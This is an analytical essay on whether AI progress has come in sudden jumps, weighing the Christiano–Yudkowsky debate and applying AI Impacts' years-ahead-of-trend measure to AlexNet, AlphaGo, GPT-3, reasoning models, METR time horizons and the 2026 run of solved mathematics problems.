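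Paul Christiano's case for smooth progress has two premises. First, when many people are making steady progress on a problem, giant jumps are unusual and typically account for little of the total. Second, many people usually work on a problem when solving it is worth a lot of money. Since AI is now worth a great deal of money, he expects progress on the things people pay for to be mostly gradual.

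AI Impacts' figures give him some support. None of the six performance measures had a century-scale jump, and robust jumps of that size accounted for an average of 14% of a trend's progress. But the study did not measure how much effort went into each trend, and Grace lists the effect of effort on jumps as an open question, so the first premise remains largely untested.

On Christiano's view, 2012 is weak evidence about what will happen later. He has described AlexNet as the leading example of a prototype that changed people's minds quickly, and says the gains since then have been larger and less surprising. He thinks computer vision was much less crowded in 2014 than in 2021, and expects any AI close to transforming the economy to have far more people working on it than computer vision had in either year. Six teams entered the 2012 ImageNet contest. If he is right, a jump was more likely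 there than in a field with billions of dollars of investment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that smooth metrics can hide an abrupt change in what matters. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. Yet the AI's IQ forms a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale.

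Yudkowsky's favourite example of a threshold is a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces k new ones on average, the number after n generations is kⁿ times the starting number. After 10,000 generations, a k of 0.999 leaves less than one neutron for every 20,000 at the start, while a k of 1.001 gives about 22,000 for every one. The difference in k is only 0.2%, but anyone measuring the energy released would see an explosion. Yudkowsky thinks AI systems able to improve themselves could cross a similar threshold.

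Christiano answers that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it, and that its contribution will at first add to that of human researchers. Suppose people produce one unit of research a year, and AI's output starts at an eighth of a unit and doubles annually. Total output in successive years is then 1.13, 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3 and 5 units. Its yearly growth rises from 11% to 67% without a jump. So even the smooth progress Christiano expects could include a much larger change in growth rate than the one around 2010.

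The two also disagree about how useful early versions of a technology are. Yudkowsky points out that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency used 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. He also cites the evolution of humans from ape-like ancestors, a short step in evolutionary time that led to spaceships. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, whereas AI companies deliberately look for what makes their products useful and would not leave an easy, valuable improvement unused for long. Yudkowsky answers that humans were never selected for building nuclear plants, yet brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals could also do that, so a small change in design can bring in many abilities at once.

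Counts of past jumps can't settle the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano, because the counts cover only what somebody chose to measure. Yudkowsky is right that a smooth trend in one metric doesn't rule out a sudden change elsewhere. But Christiano fairly complains that Yudkowsky seldom says in advance which metric will jump. Without such predictions, almost any history of AI is compatible with Yudkowsky's view.

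### One jump among many metrics

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI Impacts' study, made a different objection in the discussion of *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He argued that people usually ask whether one particular metric will jump, but no single metric determines how AI affects the world. In his view, a jump in any strategically important ability, such as reasoning or writing code, would be enough to matter.

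The arithmetic supports him. If a metric has a 0.1% chance each year of a robust century-scale jump, it has a 1% chance of one over a decade, and 20 independent metrics have an 18% chance of at least one between them. AI metrics are far from independent, though. If 20 of them are equivalent to only three independent metrics, as Vaintrob estimated for benchmarks that share a trend, the chance falls to 3%.

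AI Impacts argues against counting many narrow abilities separately, because a new ability important enough to transform the economy should also produce a jump in something broader that people already track, such as how well a system turns resources into profit. This is reasonable but assumes that the effect spreads quickly. Penicillin, for example, caused no visible sudden drop in syphilis deaths, partly because death rates respond slowly to a better drug.

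### Jumps that money buys

When the same discussion turned to the language model GPT-3, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, also distinguished jumps in spending from jumps in technology. If a developer gets a better result by spending more along a trend that researchers already understand, any jump comes from the spending. Forecasters can study budgets directly, and Shah thought a sudden leap in AI budgets was unlikely.

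Kokotajlo replied that several of AI Impacts' historical jumps came from leaps in investment. He also thought that Ajeya Cotra's forecast of advanced AI, which many people in the debate relied on, mostly assumed no such leap would occur. As he remembered it, Cotra had not checked whether any government or company might be running a secret Manhattan Project.

Shah answered with a rough calculation for 2020. A secret American project of that kind, five years old and about to finish, might have cost $1 trillion, compared with about $100 million for the largest known AI projects. That is a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. At OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months, it equals

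13.3 × 3.4 ≈ 45 months

so the project would be slightly less than four years ahead. With the later estimate of 5.7 months it would be a little over six. Either way, a ten-thousandfold leap in spending would not count as a discontinuity under AI Impacts' ten-year rule.

That result depends as much on the rule as on AI. Training compute doubled every 21 months before 2010, and at that pace the same leap would have been about 23 years ahead of trend. It also shows why Shah's distinction matters for 2012. AlexNet ran on two gaming cards, so its result didn't depend on an unusual budget. Most of the later growth in training compute, however, came from researchers using more chips and spending more money.

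## Testing later breaks in AI by the same standard

If 2012 was exceptional, the calculation that put AlexNet three to six years ahead of trend should give smaller leads for later events. The main candidates for a later break are the Go program AlphaGo, the language model GPT-3, the "reasoning" models of 2024 and the wave of mathematical proofs in 2026.

### AlphaGo

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. The following March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one. DeepMind's 2016 paper in *Nature* rated several versions of AlphaGo on the same Elo scale as Crazy Stone, one of the best earlier programs.

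| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo, 1 GPU | 2,181 |
| AlphaGo, 8 GPUs | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, 176 GPUs | 3,140 |

Grace's 2013 survey of algorithms found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Handicaps in Go are measured in stones, the extra pieces a weaker player can start with on the board. DeepMind gave Crazy Stone a four-stone start, which raised its rating by 597 points, so a stone was worth about 150 points. By that measure, AlphaGo running on eight GPUs was 6.4 stones stronger than Crazy Stone, and on 176 GPUs it was 8.1 stones stronger. If we allow for a year of normal progress between the two programs, AlphaGo was five to seven years ahead of trend.

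DeepMind later rated the version that beat Lee Sedol at 3,739. That makes it 12 stones stronger than Crazy Stone and 11 years ahead, just past AI Impacts' threshold. This probably overstates the lead, because a stone is worth more rating points between strong players than between weak ones, and games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate differences.

Extra computing power explains much of the lead in the first match. With a single GPU, AlphaGo was less than two stones better than Crazy Stone and less than a year ahead of the trend. Adding hardware accounted for 959 of the 1,211 rating points between Crazy Stone and AlphaGo's largest version. But hardware can't explain AlphaGo's later progress. The version that beat Lee Sedol used 48 of Google's AI chips during play, while its successor, AlphaGo Master, used four and had a rating of 4,858.

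By October 2017 AlphaGo Zero had reached a rating of 5,185. Ratings had risen by about 1,000 points a year since the Fan Hui match, compared with roughly 150 before it. Go had a jump at least as large as AlexNet's, followed by two years of much faster progress.

### GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. A language model's loss, or prediction error, falls smoothly as its training compute rises. OpenAI's curve was

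loss = 2.57 · C^(−0.048)

where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 used 3,640 of these, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73. OpenAI reported that the trend from smaller models had continued for another two orders of magnitude with only small deviations. GPT-3 took about 160 times as much training compute as its predecessor, GPT-2, and on this curve a 160-fold increase lowers the loss by only 22%. Whatever was sudden about GPT-3's loss was a jump that money bought.

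Scores on some tasks changed much more than the loss did. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 63.2% for GPT-2 in February 2019 to 68.0% a year later. GPT-3 then scored 76.2%, or 86.4% when its prompt included a few worked examples. Those scores are 1.4 and 3.6 years ahead of the earlier trend, and the second lead is similar to AlexNet's on the raw scale. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters added two-digit numbers correctly only about half the time, while the full version, with 175 billion, was almost always right.

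The blogger nostalgebraist called OpenAI's GPT-3 paper disappointing because the model was essentially a bigger GPT-2. But the writer Gwern Branwen thought the model's new abilities mattered precisely because they came from size alone.

METR's time horizons give a rough check on whether GPT-3 broke from the trend. Epoch AI lists horizons of about 2 seconds for GPT-2, 9 seconds for GPT-3 and 5.4 minutes for GPT-4. The horizon doubled 1.9 times in the 205 days from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the long-run doubling time at around 210 days, which makes GPT-3 about half a year ahead of trend. From GPT-3 to GPT-4 the horizon doubled every 198 days, close to the long-run rate, so there is no sign of a lasting change of pace. However, the estimate for GPT-2 is very uncertain, and two-second tasks are a poor basis for comparing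 models that could barely do any of the work.

### Eight curves and four metrics

OpenAI released the first two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Reasoning models write out their steps before answering. Developers trained them heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that succeed, such as code that passes a set of tests.

In April 2026 Epoch AI examined whether progress had sped up, using four metrics. The first two were the Epoch Capabilities Index and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The third combined several mathematics benchmarks. The fourth came from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no external tools. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each:

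| Curve | Formula for the metric after t years |
|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two that meet at a break, whichever has the better BIC |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c · ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | a + b · e^(ct) |
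| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) |

The time horizon was already on a logarithmic scale, so the straight line means exponential growth and the exponential curve means faster than exponential growth.

Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. One version kept only models that set a record, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave a value for every day, either by carrying the record forward or by interpolating between records. Interpolation prevents a burst of releases from looking like faster progress. Epoch AI then scored the curves by how well they predicted later data, and repeated the comparison after leaving out single models or blocks of days. A curve counted as one of the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these repetitions.

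Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best overall fit for these three separated reasoning models from the others, with a one-off jump for reasoning models and a slope two to three times as steep. The fourth metric, WeirdML, showed no acceleration and was best fitted by a single straight line. That may be because developers had not trained models for such restricted conditions, but WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect.

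Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual metrics, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The reasoning split also has an advantage over most of the other curves because someone has to label each model as reasoning or not, which adds information from outside the series. Companies released both kinds of model for several months, so the labels make it possible to separate the jump from the steeper slope. But in those same months, models used more computing power to answer each question, developers expanded reinforcement learning, and models began to write out their reasoning, and the labels can't be used to separate the effects of these changes.

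### How far ahead were reasoning models?

In an update with data from September 2026, Epoch AI put progress on its index at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others. The trend lines behind those rounded figures rise by 14.2 and 6.4 points a year. On 12 September 2024 the reasoning line starts at 137.3, while the older line stands at 132.6. The jump was therefore

(137.3 − 132.6) / 6.4 ≈ 0.7 years

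or about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026 the reasoning line had reached 162.0. Extended to the same date, the older line gives 143.7, so AI was then about 2.8 years ahead of its old trend. The jump accounts for a quarter of that and the steeper slope for the rest.

The old rate is the weak part of this calculation. Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models starts in March 2023 with GPT-4, which was so far ahead of its rivals that the record had risen only 0.3 points by February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus came out. The non-reasoning record then rose 11.1 points in the year to GPT-4.5, not far below the pace of reasoning models. If the old rate is based on that second year alone, the jump shrinks to about five months and the change in slope to less than a third.

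The scores of older models are grounds for the same doubt. For an earlier analysis, Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021. DeepMind's Gopher scored 104.0 that month and GPT-4 scored 125.8 fifteen months later, a rise of about 17 points a year. Measured from Google's GLaM, which came out five days after Gopher, the rise is 13 points a year. Both rates are close to the pace after 2024. The early scores have wide margins of error, but based on them, progress may have been fast, then slow, then fast again, as in speech recognition.

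Epoch AI's earlier analysis looked for one bend in the record, using the 17 models out of 149 that set records. It found growth of 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and 15.5 after. The BIC was modestly lower with the bend (47.0) than without it (50.4), and it was lower with the bend in about 80% of resampled data sets. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two slopes ran from 1.3 to 3.1. The analysis did not compare the bend with a smooth exponential, but the April 2026 study did.

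The estimated break in April 2024 seems too early for reasoning models to have caused it. Its 90% interval, March 2023 to August 2024, ends before the first reasoning model came out. The method may have made the date too early, because it required the two trend lines to meet. If the data jumped in September 2024, connected lines could reach the higher level only by bending earlier. With a jump of 4.7 points and a slope increase of about 7 points a year, the bend would come about eight months before the jump. April falls within those eight months, so the early date neither rules out reasoning models as the cause nor supports them.

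With better data, the answer might come sooner. According to a summary by Epoch AI, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubled rate of progress in simulated data within two to three months. The simulations assumed a single sharp break, and Epoch AI notes that real accelerations may be more gradual. Epoch AI's analysis of the 2024 bend in real models used data up to December 2025, about 20 months after the estimated date, and still left a 17-month interval.

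### Time horizons and the ruler behind them

Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, though by less. Epoch AI dated a 40% acceleration to October 2024. Greenblatt estimated that the horizons doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025, and saw no very large jumps despite much more reinforcement learning.

These doubling times seem fairly robust. METR's original analysis averages the human time for each task over successful attempts and treats that average as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, added the missing uncertainty and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could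 also change if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, but the public data are not enough to test this.

Equal ratios of human time may also not be equal steps in difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

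The dates suggest that correcting the scale for this artefact should make the break of late 2024 look sharper, rather than expose it as a false acceleration. GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023, and the best model of October 2024 had one of about 30 minutes. Nearly all of that growth took place where progress was easy, yet the horizon doubled only every 239 days. From OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon rose from 39 minutes to 289, doubling every 119 days on tasks where each doubling was harder to achieve.

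Written reasoning seems to matter. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any steps. GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes, and these horizons had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. So the underlying models kept improving, but much more slowly than models that could reason in writing.

### Is the faster pace general, and will it last?

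The three accelerating metrics in Epoch AI's April study rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both, which makes it easy to train models on them with reinforcement learning. Lewis's suspicion that new benchmarks and reasoning models suited each other applies here too. If the acceleration is confined to checkable tasks, it is a real break in those tasks but weak evidence of one in AI generally.

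Recent tests give this objection some weight. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update includes longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But METR's staff judged that none of the new AI evaluations designed by models were useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

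These results are more about the level of ability than its rate of improvement, since a model can fall short of a person and still be improving faster than before. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also gives evidence about the rate. He compared horizons estimated from the Epoch index with those that OpenAI and Google reported for work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 and 41 times longer than the companies' figures. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Four months is a short period, but if the gap in growth rates lasted, benchmark progress would increasingly overstate progress at work.

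Another objection is that the boost may be temporary. Reinforcement learning once used a small share of training compute, so developers could expand it much faster than their total budgets. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow no faster than those budgets. This is the compute overhang argument again, applied to one stage of training. If it is right, progress should eventually slow.

The index shows no slowdown up to mid-2026. The record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Lee gives a score of 166 for OpenAI's next leading model in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to earlier models, reaches about the same level in September 2026. The faster pace has therefore lasted about two years, which is too long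 to be only the effect of one lucky release, but much shorter than the run of fast growth in training compute after 2010.

### A further acceleration in 2026?

A record that stays on its post-2024 line is evidence against another break, at least on this index. People suspected one mainly because of Anthropic's Mythos models. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the index, putting it four months ahead of trend. Outside estimates for Epoch AI's index had it on trend.

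Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much bigger model. He doubted that AI was already speeding up its own development by enough to matter. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Mythos made them four times as productive, but Todd found an outside estimate of 1.6 times more plausible. Because research also needs computing power, he thought a gain of that size would speed up AI progress by only about 1.2 times.

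Revenue is one measure with a true zero, and it did accelerate. Todd finds that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. When the faster-growing company becomes a bigger part of the total, total growth speeds up even if neither company's growth does, much as an overall trend can bend when one S-curve replaces another.

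In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no earlier public model had, and METR judged it a roughly on-trend advance, although the tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR's time horizon estimates have the same problem. In a February progress report, METR (2026) noted that most of the tasks behind its original estimates had taken people eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. At the 2025 doubling time, the central estimate was about three months ahead of trend, and the interval ran from two months behind to fourteen months ahead, so the test could have detected only a very large jump.

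Evidence from inside Anthropic might settle more, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Newsroom America, the assessment found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at the company. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) used METR's published chart of Anthropic's index and thought the points fitted a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. The 2024 break had the same shape, but this is one reader's fit to a handful of points, several from unnamed models.

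### Thirty-two open problems

In mathematics, by contrast, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-mentioned open problems in six months of 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. These counts come from *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), which ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. The 32 include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with internal Claude models.

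If at most 31 problems fell in the 34 years before 2026, the earlier rate was at most 0.91 a year. The years-ahead calculation gives

32 / 0.91 − 0.5 ≈ 35 years

The most demanding baseline available assumes a record-breaking four solved problems every year, which gives 32/4 − 0.5 = 7.5 years. So mathematics was between 7.5 and 35 years ahead, depending on the baseline. AI Impacts' method would normally use the average rate, which makes this a clear ten-year jump. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because if problems were solved independently at four a year, 32 or more would be solved in six months less than once in 10²⁶ such periods.

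The metric is more questionable than the arithmetic, because a different list of problems gives a very different baseline. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, many of them obscure. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, although some of the solutions were older. That is about 67 a year, so solving 32 would ordinarily take about half a year. The top 100 are far harder and more important, which is why solving them is remarkable, but also why so few were solved before and why the jump looks so large when measured in years of earlier progress.

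The amount of effort also changed. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 problems in one day. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026) reports that its model had tried about 4,000 problems, and that 63% of the 372 results were full solutions. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted, using an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on each. No human group could attempt 4,000 major open problems like this. The single release date also makes the change look more abrupt than the work behind it, though this hardly affects a six-month total.

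A smooth rise in ability could produce such a burst. Suppose a model's chance of solving a problem is σ(C − D), the S-curve used in the Epoch index, with difficulty D fixed at 6 and capability C rising by one unit a year from zero. Out of 100 such problems, the expected number it can solve in successive years is 0.2, 0.7, 1.8, 4.7, 12, 27 and 50. C rises steadily, but the number of solved problems stays near zero for the first few years and then climbs quickly. Benchmarks fit this account. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, a gap of about five months of progress at the current rate rather than decades.

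It is too early to say whether 2026 brought mathematics a jump or a lasting change of rate, since the whole departure lies within one six-month interval. This series also won't be useful for answering the question for long, because at 64 problems a year the remaining 68 would run out in just over a year.

### No index reaches back to 2012

AlexNet's lead of three to six years is larger than the jump from reasoning models, similar to AlphaGo's first lead and GPT-3's lead on one language test, and smaller than the 2026 count on most baselines. Size alone doesn't make 2012 stand out. But the leads are hard to compare because each comes from a different metric, and the one index that could put several of these events on a common scale starts too late.

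The current Epoch Capabilities Index leaves out models from before 2023. When Epoch AI relaxed its rules to include older ones, it found only two usable models from 2019 and 2020, and extended the index back only to December 2021. METR's time horizons begin with GPT-2 in 2019, at about two seconds. AlexNet has no time horizon because it can't attempt software tasks.

Entering more data would not fix this, because the index links benchmarks through models tested on several of them. If one model is tested on A and B and another on B and C, their scores on B connect all three. Modern language models can be tested on almost any text benchmark, so they provide many links. In 2012 a speech recogniser, a chess program and an image classifier had no test in common, and statistics cannot compare their general capability if they had none.

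A narrower index, covering only vision, might be possible. Cireşan and colleagues tried one family of networks on digits, traffic signs and small photographs, and R-CNN connected ImageNet with PASCAL VOC. A researcher who ran the older hand-designed methods and the new networks on all these image collections could place them on one scale, with many more points before 2012 than the two from ImageNet's contests. That would allow the same comparison of curves that Epoch AI made for 2024.

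Even then, a precise answer is unlikely. The estimate of the 2024 break drew on 149 models, dozens of benchmarks and a four-year record, yet the speed-up could still have been anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and its date was uncertain by 17 months.
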